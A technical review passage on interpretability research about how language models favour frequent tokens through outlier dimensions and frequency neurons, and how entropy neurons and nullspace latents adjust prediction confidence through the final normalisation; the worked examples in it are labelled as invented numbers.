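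Many late latents still scored low. When Arad and colleagues steered text generation with latents from layers 16 to 25 of the smaller model, the expected tokens appeared about 0.8 times per text. Keeping only latents with high output scores raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4. A projection is thus an unreliable guide to a latent's effect even fairly late in the network. The study provides little evidence about alphabet latents, since a random sample of 100 latents from layer 25 would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 114. The output score is also based on a single token. A test of the R latent should add up the probability of all tokens that start with R, at the activation strengths that occur in ordinary text.

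## A constant push toward common tokens

Without any information about the preceding text, the best prediction gives each token a probability equal to its share of the corpus. This is the unigram distribution, which gives the highest probabilities to common words such as "the". *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) describes how to build this distribution into a model before training by adding log p(t) to the logit of each token t, where p(t) is the token's share of the training data. If the network contributes nothing else to the logits, the softmax turns log p(t) back into p(t), and the model outputs the unigram distribution.

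In the models discussed so far, a logit is a dot product with no such bias. But a coordinate of the final vector can act as a bias if its value hardly changes from token to token. If coordinate i always equals 20, it adds 20·u_i(t) to the logit of token t, where u_i(t) is the i-th entry of the token's unembedding row. If common tokens have larger i-th entries than rare ones, the coordinate raises their logits relative to those of rare tokens in every context. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) found that several open models have coordinates of roughly this kind.

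### Finding the outlier dimensions

Macocco and colleagues studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They cut 50,000 fragments of 101 words from WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. Each model read the first 100 words of a fragment and predicted the first token of the last word. The researchers recorded the final vector after the last normalisation, where a coordinate can affect the logits only through the unembedding.

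A value counts as extreme if its absolute value is in the largest 1 percent of all values in the layer across all fragments. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose median value is extreme, so it has extreme values on at least half of the fragments. In Pythia-12B, which has 5,120 coordinates, 2.56 million values are extreme, and the model's 36 outlier dimensions account for at least 900,000 of them.

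Each model had between 3,584 and 5,120 dimensions, and the number that were outliers ranged from 4 in OPT-13B to 38 in Qwen-14B. In six of the models, the last layer had many more outlier dimensions than the layers before it, and most of them were not outliers in earlier layers. They may appear this late because they help produce the output.

### Removing them, and keeping nothing else

To test the effect of the outlier dimensions, Macocco and colleagues set them to zero and let the model predict the next token. They also tried keeping only the outlier dimensions and setting the rest to zero.

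| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Accuracy without them | Distinct tokens predicted | Distinct tokens without them | Distinct tokens with only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
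| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

Setting the outlier dimensions to zero lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points in the first five models and made their predictions more varied. Setting an equal number of randomly chosen coordinates to zero never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percent. When only its 36 outlier dimensions were kept, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments and "a" for 5,015. It was right 4.7 percent of the time, which is possible because these two words make up 7.5 percent of the correct answers. With 36 random coordinates instead, it was right less than 0.1 percent of the time but predicted about 7,250 different tokens. Qwen-14B was right 1.3 percent of the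 time with only its outlier dimensions, and it predicted about 10,200 different tokens with 38 random coordinates.

The random coordinates match the outliers in number but not in size. The average outlier dimension was at least eight standard deviations above the mean in every model, so zeroing it changes the final vector far more than zeroing an ordinary coordinate. This would probably reduce accuracy whatever the outliers did, but their size alone does not explain why the lost predictions were mainly common words.

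Macocco and colleagues measured this loss by plotting how often each token was the top prediction against how common it is in WikiText-103, with both on logarithmic scales. For Pythia-12B, removing the outlier dimensions lowered the slope from 1.35 to 0.74. These slopes mean that the model predicts a token about 22 times as often as one that is a tenth as common, but only 5.5 times as often without those dimensions. The slope fell in every model except StableLM-12B, though only slightly in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B.

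The researchers take a slope above 1 to mean that the full model predicts common words too often, but the plot counts only top predictions. If "the" has a probability of 30 percent at a hundred positions and no other token exceeds 5 percent, "the" is the top prediction all hundred times, even if its probability is exactly right.

### Splitting the logit

How can a model predict a rare word if it constantly favours common ones? One possibility is that the outlier dimensions reverse their effect when a common word would be wrong. Another is that their effect stays the same and the other coordinates outweigh it. To find out, Macocco and colleagues split each logit in two. If c is the normalised final vector and O is the set of outlier dimensions, then

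logit(t) = Σ c_i u_i(t) over i in O + Σ c_i u_i(t) over all other i

In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions add about 5 to the logits of the common tokens they promote, which is comparable to the contribution of the other 5,084 coordinates. The model predicts some tokens, such as "States", equally often with and without the outliers. When it predicts "States", the outliers still add about 5 to the logit of "the" and only a little to that of "States", but the other coordinates add enough to "States" to put it ahead.

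The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Text so far | Candidate | From outliers | From other coordinates | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in the United" | the | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| | States | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| "at the end of" | the | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| | May | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| "They sailed to" | the | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| | Norway | 1 | 6 | 7 |

In all three contexts, the outliers raise the logit of "the" by 4 relative to the other candidate, which multiplies its odds against that candidate by exp(4), about 55. This changes the top prediction only after "They sailed to", where the other coordinates put "Norway" ahead by 2, so the model would predict "Norway" without the outliers. Across thousands of fragments, such close cases would produce the greater variety that Macocco and colleagues saw.

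The choice of tokens partly determined the result, since a token that the model predicts equally often without the outliers must get most of its support from elsewhere. But the choice did not guarantee that the outliers would keep favouring "the" in the same contexts, and the fact that they did is the evidence against a reversal. The pattern was similar in the other four models with a clear effect. In OLMo2-13B, the outliers lower all the logits examined, but they lower those of common tokens less. This still favours common tokens, because the model's predictions depend only on differences between logits.

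A constant push toward common tokens also fits a broader pattern in language models' predictions. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* found that the same frequent tokens are among the likely candidates in a great many contexts, although the context affects which ones.

### Sources of the large values

Since the outliers barely respond to context, Macocco and colleagues expected fixed weights to produce them. They looked for entries more than three standard deviations from the mean in the weights of the final normalisation and in the singular vectors of the last MLP's output matrix. These vectors are the directions in which the matrix can produce the largest outputs.

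In Pythia-12B, the second singular vector had 43 such entries, and 25 of them were in outlier dimensions, compared with 0.3 expected by chance. The final LayerNorm's multiplying weights γ had 52, with 16 in outlier dimensions, and its added weights β had 39, with 20 in outlier dimensions. In Llama-8B and OPT-13B, only the MLP seemed to contribute. These overlaps are far too large to be coincidence, but the researchers did not change any of the weights to see whether the outliers disappeared.

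The β weights are the simplest source of this push, because they add the same amount, u(t) · β, to the logit of token t in every context. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) had already found this effect in GPT-2 and in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Removing a LayerNorm bias just before the output made frequent words less likely and rare words more likely. Weakening the bias by a suitable amount made generated text more varied but no less fluent. But five of the eight models Macocco and colleagues studied have no β, so they must produce the push another way.

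A model could also spread the same push across thousands of coordinates. The training algorithm may explain why single coordinates stand out. In an experiment posted on the LessWrong forum, Caples trained the same 12-million-parameter model with two algorithms. Some coordinates developed extreme values with Adam, which scales the updates of each weight separately, but none did with stochastic gradient descent, which treats all directions alike. A model can therefore favour common tokens without having outlier dimensions.

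### Emergence during training

Pythia-12B is useful for studying training because its developers published copies of it from many stages.

| Training step | Outlier dimensions | Shared with the final model | Accuracy | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4% | 26.5% |
| 3,000 | 22 | 7 | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
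| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

At step 500, the model predicted only 667 different tokens and overused words such as "the", "that" and "of". It had just one outlier dimension at that point, so it must have favoured common words by other means. This early preference is consistent with *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), which found that models learn frequent tokens early in training and rare ones much later.

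Outlier dimensions became numerous around steps 3,000 to 4,000, but removing them at that stage reduced performance by less than half a percentage point. The drop grew to 8.7 points by the end of training, even though the model then had slightly fewer outlier dimensions than at step 4,000. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the model gradually concentrated the preference for common tokens in these dimensions, which left the others free to respond to context.

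### Models that do not fit

Three of the eight models behaved differently. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outlier dimensions reduced performance by at most 0.4 points, and the dimensions' combined contribution to the logits of the tokens they most favoured was nearly zero. With only its four outlier dimensions kept, OPT-13B predicted "I" for 46,181 of the 50,000 fragments. Since those dimensions add almost nothing to the logit of "I", the researchers suspect that "I" is the model's default prediction when the other coordinates are missing.

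OPT-13B and Gemma-9B are also the only two of the eight models with tied embeddings. There, a large unembedding entry for a common token is also part of that token's input vector, which might be a disadvantage of storing frequency this way. With only two examples, the match could be a coincidence, and Macocco and colleagues do not identify the cause of the difference.

StableLM-12B relies heavily on its outlier dimensions, but they do not push it toward common tokens. Removing them lowered accuracy by 19 points and made the predictions much less varied. The slope of the frequency plot rose from 1.27 to 1.72, so the model predicted common tokens even more often.

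*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) had already found that outlier values in BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, were correlated with how common a token is, most strongly in the middle layers. According to Macocco and colleagues, in that study BERT also predicted more frequent tokens after the outliers were removed, the opposite of their own main result. They point out that BERT is a different kind of model and that the two studies defined outliers differently. The StableLM-12B result shows that an outlier dimension can have a different function even among models that predict the next token.

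### Massive activations and residual sinks

Outlier dimensions are easy to confuse with two other kinds of extreme values.

| Kind | Tokens with extreme values | Layers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive activation | A few, such as the first token or punctuation marks | Mainly the middle | Helps attention heads settle on that token |
| Residual sink | Most | Throughout the network | Shrinks the other coordinates during normalisation |
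| Outlier dimension | At least half | Mainly the last | Usually raises the logits of common tokens |

Massive activations can be about 1,000 times the average value, and a model typically has no more than four. They are related to attention sinks. An attention head's weights across tokens must add up to 1, so when no token is useful to the head, most of the weight goes to a token that contributes little to the head's output. Macocco and colleagues applied a criterion from *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) to their eight models and found no massive activations in the last layer.

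The difference matters for SAEs because massive activations create variance, while an outlier dimension that is equally large on every token creates none. Delisle and Tan found that massive activations create so much variance along one direction that an SAE could explain 99.96 percent of the total and still miss a third of the variance outside that direction.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) named fixed coordinates with large values on most tokens "residual sinks", a description that would also fit many outlier dimensions. But it proposed a different function for them, which is to rescale the other coordinates through RMSNorm while contributing almost nothing themselves. Take a vector with 999 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 100. Its root mean square is about 3.3, so RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary coordinates from 1 to 0.3. The large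 coordinate becomes 30, but if its weight γ is 0.004, it ends up at only 0.12.

In one of Qiu and colleagues' models, the coordinate with the residual sink had weights far below 1 at every layer, with a minimum of 0.004. Replacing the normalisation with a function that treats each coordinate separately reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 73, but it also made training less stable and the model's predictions worse. The rescaling therefore seems useful, although the researchers do not know why.

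The two accounts need not conflict, because Qiu and colleagues describe coordinates that are large before normalisation and small afterwards, while Macocco and colleagues selected coordinates that stay large. A residual sink with a weight of 0.004 would probably not qualify as an outlier dimension.

### Token frequency neurons

A constant push cannot adjust to how much information the model has about the next token, but Stolfo and colleagues found individual neurons that can. A neuron here is one entry in the hidden layer of an MLP, with an activation that changes from token to token and a fixed vector of output weights.

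They worked mainly with Pythia 410M because its training data is public, which let them compute the unigram distribution p. The less certain the model was, the closer its predictions tended to be to this distribution. To find neurons responsible for this, they defined a log-frequency direction with one entry per token:

v(t) = log p(t) − the average of log p over the vocabulary

Adding a·v to the logits multiplies the odds of one token against another by the ratio of their frequencies, raised to the power a. With a = 0.5, if one token is 100 times as common as another, its odds against the other are multiplied by 10. A negative a favours the rarer token.

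The next step was to measure how much of each neuron's effect went through this direction. They replaced the neuron's activation with its average and recorded how much the model's loss changed. Then they repeated the calculation with the logits' component along v restored to its original value:

l̃ = l′ + [(l · v − l′ · v) / ‖v‖²] v

Here l is the vector of original logits and l′ is the vector after the replacement. If most of the change in loss disappears, the neuron acts mainly by favouring or suppressing tokens according to their frequency.

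Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with frequencies of 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent. All the logits are invented.

| | the | house | bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-frequency direction v | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Original logits | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Logits after replacing the neuron's activation | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Logits with the component along v restored | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The original logits have a dot product of 2 with v, and the altered ones have −2. The difference is 4, and ‖v‖² is 8, so the correction is 0.5·v, or (1, 0, −1). If the correct token is "bridge", replacing the neuron's activation changes the loss by 1.06, but by only 0.06 once the component along v is restored. About 94 percent of this neuron's effect therefore goes through the frequency direction.

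Stolfo and colleagues called neurons with a large share of this kind token frequency neurons. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, the share reached about 60 percent. These neurons can matter as much as entropy neurons, which change confidence through the final normalisation, but in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons changed the distance between the predictions and the unigram distribution much more. GPT-2 Small's training data is not available, so Stolfo and colleagues estimated its token frequencies from a public substitute.

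As the activation of neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M (23.417) rises, the model's predictions become less confident and move closer to the unigram distribution, even though the neuron's output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model, on average, gives common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants. For example, if "the" makes up 5 percent of a corpus and the model gives it 40 percent, lowering its logit brings the prediction closer to the unigram distribution.

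The same neuron can also make the model more confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repetition, which it can predict by copying. The neuron became more active during the repetition. When they limited its activation to its average during the first occurrence of the passage, the predictions became less certain. This is probably because suppressing common tokens raises confidence when the leading candidate is rare, as a copied word often is, but lowers it when the leading candidate is common.

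Outlier dimensions and token frequency neurons could be parts of one mechanism, in which the outlier dimensions supply a fixed preference for common tokens and the neurons adjust it to the context. A neuron that suppresses common tokens would be useful if the fixed preference were often too strong. Macocco and colleagues mention a possible connection but leave it to future research. So far, the evidence comes from different models, although Pythia-12B and Pythia 410M belong to the same family. A first test would be to measure how much of neuron 23.417's output goes into the outlier dimensions of its own model.

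### Common tokens early, rare tokens late

Common tokens also dominate the predictions decoded from a model's first layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B with the tuned lens, which resembles the logit lens but first passes each layer's vector through a linear map trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the model's actual output. Roughly 80 percent of those early predictions changed by the last layer.

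The tuned lens could produce this pattern by itself. If a layer's vector contains little information about the next token, a lens trained to match the model's output does best by predicting common tokens, whether or not the model has made a guess. Gupta and colleagues tested for a related bias by training a lens in which "the" counted for a thousandth of its usual weight. In the early layers, "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction. They conclude that the pattern reflects the information in those layers.

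With the ordinary logit lens, they found instead that most early predictions were tokens outside the 1,000 most common. They attribute this to the logit lens's well-known failure to decode early layers. Under the tuned lens, common tokens come first because little context is available yet. The outlier dimensions cannot be the cause, since most appear only near the output.

Rare tokens become the top prediction in later layers than common ones. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first ranked top around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives first ranked top closer to layer 20. The difference is partly due to the early preference for common words. A lens that output "the" at every position would match the model's final prediction from the first layer wherever that prediction was "the", even if no computation had finished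 early.

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) measured the layer at which a model's top prediction stops changing, but did not separate common tokens from rare ones. In five of six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. In gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, the median token settled 87 percent of the way through the layers. Many predictions can therefore still change when the outlier dimensions appear, so a constant push toward common tokens could decide some of them.

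A model may use the same mechanism for common and rare tokens despite a difference in timing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of five Pythia models that copy a token from earlier in the text. They repeated the search with tokens from four frequency ranges and found a different set of connections for each. But connections found with common tokens also worked for rare ones, and vice versa. They found no reliable evidence that the models process the frequency ranges differently in this task. Macocco and colleagues' results are also consistent with a shared mechanism, because the outliers contribute in the same way whichever token the model predicts.

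### Outlier dimensions and dense latents

An outlier dimension has extreme values on at least half of all inputs, so an SAE might represent it with a dense latent. No published study seems to have checked this. It would depend on how much the dimension's value varies, because an SAE can represent a constant with its decoder bias instead of a latent.

Suppose a coordinate is normally distributed with a mean of 20. The SAE's bias supplies the 20, and two opposite latents with thresholds of 0.5 represent the deviations from it. If the standard deviation is 0.3, each latent is active on about 5 percent of tokens and neither is dense. If the standard deviation is 2, each is active on about 40 percent. The densities don't depend on the mean. Macocco and colleagues found that the values of some outlier dimensions are correlated with the frequency of the predicted token, so these dimensions do vary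 somewhat. Any dense latents would represent this variation and not the constant push.

Sparse autoencoders may behave differently if the bias has not learned the average activation. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) studied coordinates whose average is large compared with their variation, in 454 combinations of model and layer. At the start of training, latents that point away from the average vector have negative pre-activations on every token, so they are inactive. They can recover once the bias has learned the average, but this can take far too long. Subtracting the average before training solved the problem in every model tested.

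The same reasoning suggests that latents pointing along the average vector would start out active on almost every token. If training ended before the bias had adjusted enough, some might remain dense. This is one possible origin of the very dense latents that Sun and colleagues found to be aligned with the decoder bias.

Where researchers measure also matters. Gemma Scope's SAEs read the residual stream before the final normalisation, while Macocco and colleagues looked for outliers after it. In a model with LayerNorm, the input to an SAE placed before the final normalisation would not include the part of the push that comes from β, and γ would not yet have amplified the rest.

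The main evidence on late dense latents comes from Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma-9B model in the outlier study is Gemma 2 9B, a larger model in the same family, and outlier dimensions have almost no effect in it. If the smaller model is similar, its dense latents are unlikely to come from outlier dimensions. The smaller model could still favour common tokens along a direction that involves many coordinates, which an SAE could represent as easily as an outlier dimension.

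Llama would be a better place to look because outlier dimensions have a clear effect in Llama-8B, and Llama Scope covers the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers could compute the direct logit effects of each dense latent in the last layer and correlate them with log token frequency. The same calculation would be worthwhile for Gemma 2 2B, because none of the six tests Sun and colleagues used measures an effect on common tokens. Latents with such an effect could be among the dense ones they left unexplained.

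## Features that set how confident the prediction is

Alphabet latents and outlier dimensions favour some tokens over others. A model can also change how confident a prediction is, without changing the order of the tokens, by multiplying all the logits by the same positive number. A factor below 1 brings the logits closer together, which makes the prediction less confident, and a factor above 1 does the opposite. The final normalisation can do this because it divides the whole residual stream vector by one number that grows with the vector's length. A feature that lengthens the vector without pointing toward any token therefore shrinks every logit.

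### The effective null space

Such a feature needs a direction that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. Singular value decomposition finds these directions by splitting the unembedding matrix W, which has one row per token and one column per coordinate, into three parts:

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors v_1, v_2 and so on, which are directions in the residual stream. Each has a singular value σ_i on the diagonal of Σ, and the values run from largest to smallest. Moving the normalised vector by one unit along v_i changes the logits by σ_i times a fixed pattern over the vocabulary, which is the matching column of U. The total size of the change that a vector y makes to the logits is therefore

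‖Wy‖² = Σ σ_i² (v_i · y)²

Directions with a singular value of zero don't affect any logit and together form the null space. In a trained model, the smallest singular values are tiny but rarely zero, so researchers call the directions with these values the effective null space.

The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small has 768 singular values, and Stolfo and colleagues found that they drop sharply to nearly zero around number 755, so about a dozen directions have hardly any direct influence on the prediction. This is surprising because the vocabulary is large enough for the matrix to use all 768. Dropout may be partly responsible. This training technique sets random activations to zero, which encourages a model to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout. The version trained with dropout had generally lower singular values, and the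 gap was widest for the ten or so smallest.

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) found that the direction with the largest singular value in Meta's LLaMA2 models closely reflects token frequency.

### Lowering confidence by adding length

Suppose the final residual stream vector is (2, 0, 0, n) and the model has two tokens, with unembedding rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). The unembedding matrix has singular values 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the fourth coordinate lies in its null space. If all its weights γ equal 1, RMSNorm divides the vector by r = √((4 + n²) / 4).

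| n | r | Logits | Probability of the first token | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 3.46 | 2 | (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 7.75 | 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The entropy is −Σ p ln p, which is at most 0.69 for two tokens. It rises with n even though both tokens' rows are zero in the fourth coordinate, and the first token remains the more likely one. Doubling r has the same effect as raising a chatbot's sampling temperature from 1 to 2. Under RMSNorm, a change in length alone never alters the ranking of the tokens. Under LayerNorm it can alter the ranking slightly, because β is added after the division and its contribution does not shrink.

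The formula squares n, so −3.46 lowers confidence as much as 3.46 does. Whether a feature raises or lowers confidence therefore depends on what the null space already contains. If n is 3.46 on average, a feature that adds 4.29 raises the entropy to 0.66 and one that subtracts 3.46 lowers it to 0.37, so two opposite latents along this line would have opposite effects. If n were zero on average, both would lower confidence.

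The added component also has to be large to lengthen the vector much. Adding a perpendicular component of length 10 to a vector of length 100 increases its length to only 100.5, while adding one of length 100 increases it to 141.

### Entropy neurons

Researchers first found this mechanism in individual neurons. Katz and Belinkov (2023) noticed neurons in GPT-2 that had large output weights but little apparent influence on the logits. The large weights suggested that these neurons had some function, since weight decay should have shrunk the weights of a useless neuron. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found them again and named them entropy neurons, because increasing their activation changed the entropy of the prediction more than increasing the activation of other neurons did. Stolfo and colleagues then worked out how they operate.

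To find candidates in the last layer, Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons with a high weight norm and a low value of

LogitVar(w) = variance over all tokens t of u(t) · w / (‖u(t)‖ ‖w‖)

Here w is the neuron's vector of output weights and u(t) is the unembedding row of token t. The variance is taken over cosine similarities, so the lengths of the vectors don't affect it. A low variance again means little direct influence on the probabilities. The six neurons selected in GPT-2 Small write almost exclusively to the effective null space.

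The next experiment tested whether these neurons act through the normalisation. As with token frequency neurons, the researchers measured a neuron's total effect by replacing its activation with its average, here on 25,600 tokens of web text. Then they repeated the replacement but kept the divisor in the LayerNorm at its original value, which left only the direct effect. The share of the effect that goes through the normalisation is

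1 − direct effect / total effect

In the two-token example, replacing n = 3.46 with 0 changes the loss by 0.19 if the first token is correct and by 0.81 if the second is. With r frozen at 2, the logits stay at (1, 0) and the loss does not change, so the share of the effect that passes through r is 100 percent.

The total and direct effects barely differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but they differed substantially for the six entropy neurons. For some of these six, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The share of the effect that goes through the normalisation reached about 80 percent in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2. It was only 30 to 40 percent in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, a predecessor of Gemma 2 2B, so most of the effect in those models comes from something other than length.

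### A hedge against confident mistakes

Lower confidence increases the loss slightly when the model's most likely token is correct and reduces it by more when that token is wrong. In the example, raising n from 0 to 3.46 increases the loss by 0.19 in the first case and reduces it by 0.81 in the second. The change reduces the average loss if the most likely token is wrong more than about 19 percent of the time.

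Neuron 11.2378, number 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, lowers the model's confidence on real text. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its average, the loss fell slightly where the model had been right and rose where it had been confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly gave a high probability to "otherapy" after the fragment "Mes", and the neuron's high activation there reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same pattern.

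Stolfo and colleagues also gave GPT-2 Small the repeated passages they used for neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially during the repetition. When they held neuron 11.2378 at its average activation from the first occurrence of the passage, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 percent. Entropy is already low during a repetition, so a large percentage drop can be modest in absolute terms. In ordinary text with a repeated sequence of six tokens, the same intervention cut entropy by up to 20 percent.

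Part of this neuron's input comes from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. The neuron's activation during the repetition was normally about 9. It fell to about 4 when researchers forced the most important induction head to attend only to the first token, but stayed near 8 when they replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text. That average contains no information about which token to copy, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating.

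Neuron 11.2870 is active only during the first few tokens of a repetition, when copying the earlier text is most likely to be wrong. For example, if "Mr. Smith" appears in a text and "Mr." appears again later, the next word might be a different name.

### Later tests in other models

If entropy neurons work through the normalisation, they should stop working in a model whose normalisation divides by a constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such models from GPT-2. They replaced the divisor in each LayerNorm with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time, and continued training so the model could adapt. In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activation of any of the top three entropy neurons with its average increased the loss. In the modified model, this increase disappeared.

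Part of that drop came from the extra training, because the effect also shrank in a control model that received the same training but kept its LayerNorm. The modified model was also overconfident. Its predictions had an average entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original, and its predicted probabilities matched its accuracy less well. The researchers doubt that losing the entropy neurons fully explains the overconfidence, since the rest of the network also had to adapt. On text like its training data, the modified model's loss was only 0.025 higher than the control's, so a model can do without this mechanism and perform almost as well if it has a chance to adjust.

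Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for entropy neurons in newer models and tested whether they restrain copying. Each prompt made a false statement and then repeated the start of it, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy the false answer, give the true one it learned in training, or produce something else. The researchers replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average and counted how many answers changed type. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of neurons.

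| Model | Answers that changed type | Percentile among random sets | "Something else" answers that became copies | Same, with random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 99 | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 98 | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 91 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

In Mistral-7B, the shift toward copying came instead from the true answers, 2.2 percent of which became copies. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. The effect is larger than chance in most of the models but involves at most one answer in a hundred.

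Changes in confidence alone cannot explain these results. The models always gave their most likely token, and Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B use RMSNorm, so changing the length of the final vector could not have changed any answer. The neurons must also have had some direct effect on the logits. In Llama-3-8B, unlike in GPT-2, the selected neurons had relatively low weight norms, so they would need very high activations to lengthen the vector much. Low logit variance may therefore be a poor guide to a neuron's role in Llama-3-8B.

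Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, often makes a model overconfident. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the entropy neurons of Llama and Mistral models before and after post-training and found largely the same ones. They conclude that entropy neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. However, the same neurons could still contribute to it if earlier layers activate them more strongly after post-training.

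### Nullspace latents in Gemma 2 2B

Sun and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in the SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They took the ten directions with the smallest singular values, out of 2,304, and measured how much of each latent's encoder direction e lies in the space they span:

α = ‖V₀ᵀ e‖ / ‖e‖

The ten directions are the columns of V₀. A latent that reads only from the space they span has an α of 1, while a random direction has an α of about 0.07. Only 0.4 percent of latents have an α above the cutoff of 0.2, and 75 percent of those are dense.

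The cutoff is more lenient than a reader would expect from the name. Because α is a ratio of lengths, a value of 0.2 means that only 4 percent of the squared length lies in the null space. This is still about nine times the share expected by chance, and the high share of dense latents in this small group is hard to explain as a coincidence.

It is hard to tell what nullspace latents do from the text on which they are active. The tokens they appear to promote are mostly "under-trained" ones, which are in the vocabulary but almost never appeared in training. Such a list would be expected for a direction with little direct effect, because some tokens always rank highest, even if every score is close to zero.

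Sun and colleagues therefore intervened on the latents with α above 0.3, using one from each antipodal pair. For each latent, they fixed the residual stream's component along the latent's decoder direction at a constant taken from the SAE's decoder bias, so that the component no longer carried information about the current token. They then measured the change in the prediction's entropy on 10,000 tokens of web text and compared it with the change for 50 randomly selected latents.

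Some of the nullspace latents changed the entropy much more than the random ones, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. Holding its component constant made the predictions more confident, so the signal normally lowers confidence on balance. When the researchers repeated the intervention with the RMSNorm divisor frozen, the entropy changed much less. Much of the effect therefore comes from the length of the vector, as with entropy neurons. The combined activation of latent 14325 and its opposite, latent 13748, also correlates strongly with the entropy of the prediction.

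The frozen-divisor test is better evidence than the comparison with random latents. Dense latents probably vary more than random ones, so holding them fixed is a larger intervention, and that alone could explain a larger change in entropy. The frozen-divisor test avoids this problem because it compares the same intervention on the same latent, with the normalisation's divisor frozen and with it free to change.

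### Reading from the null space and writing to it

Latent 14325 may not be the SAE's version of Gemma's entropy neurons, because the two studies selected their components differently. Stolfo and colleagues chose neurons by their output weights, which determine what the neurons add to the residual stream, while Sun and colleagues chose latents by their encoder directions, which determine what the SAE detects there. A latent whose encoder direction lies in the null space responds to content in that space, but its decoder direction could point partly elsewhere. Sun and colleagues' intervention removed the component along the decoder direction, so a latent that passed the alignment test could still have a direct effect on the logits.

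The results show that the model's confidence depends on the signal that latent 14325 detects, and that the normalisation is involved. They don't show which part of Gemma 2 2B produces the signal, which could be neurons in the last MLP, an attention layer, or a much earlier block. They also don't show whether the model has entropy neurons of the kind found in GPT-2.

It would also help to measure α for the decoder directions of the same latents, and to measure how much the activation of latent 14325 changes when researchers replace each last-layer neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time. If a few neurons with output weights in the null space accounted for most of the latent's activity, the two findings would describe the same mechanism.

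### Attention sinks as a possible explanation for the rest

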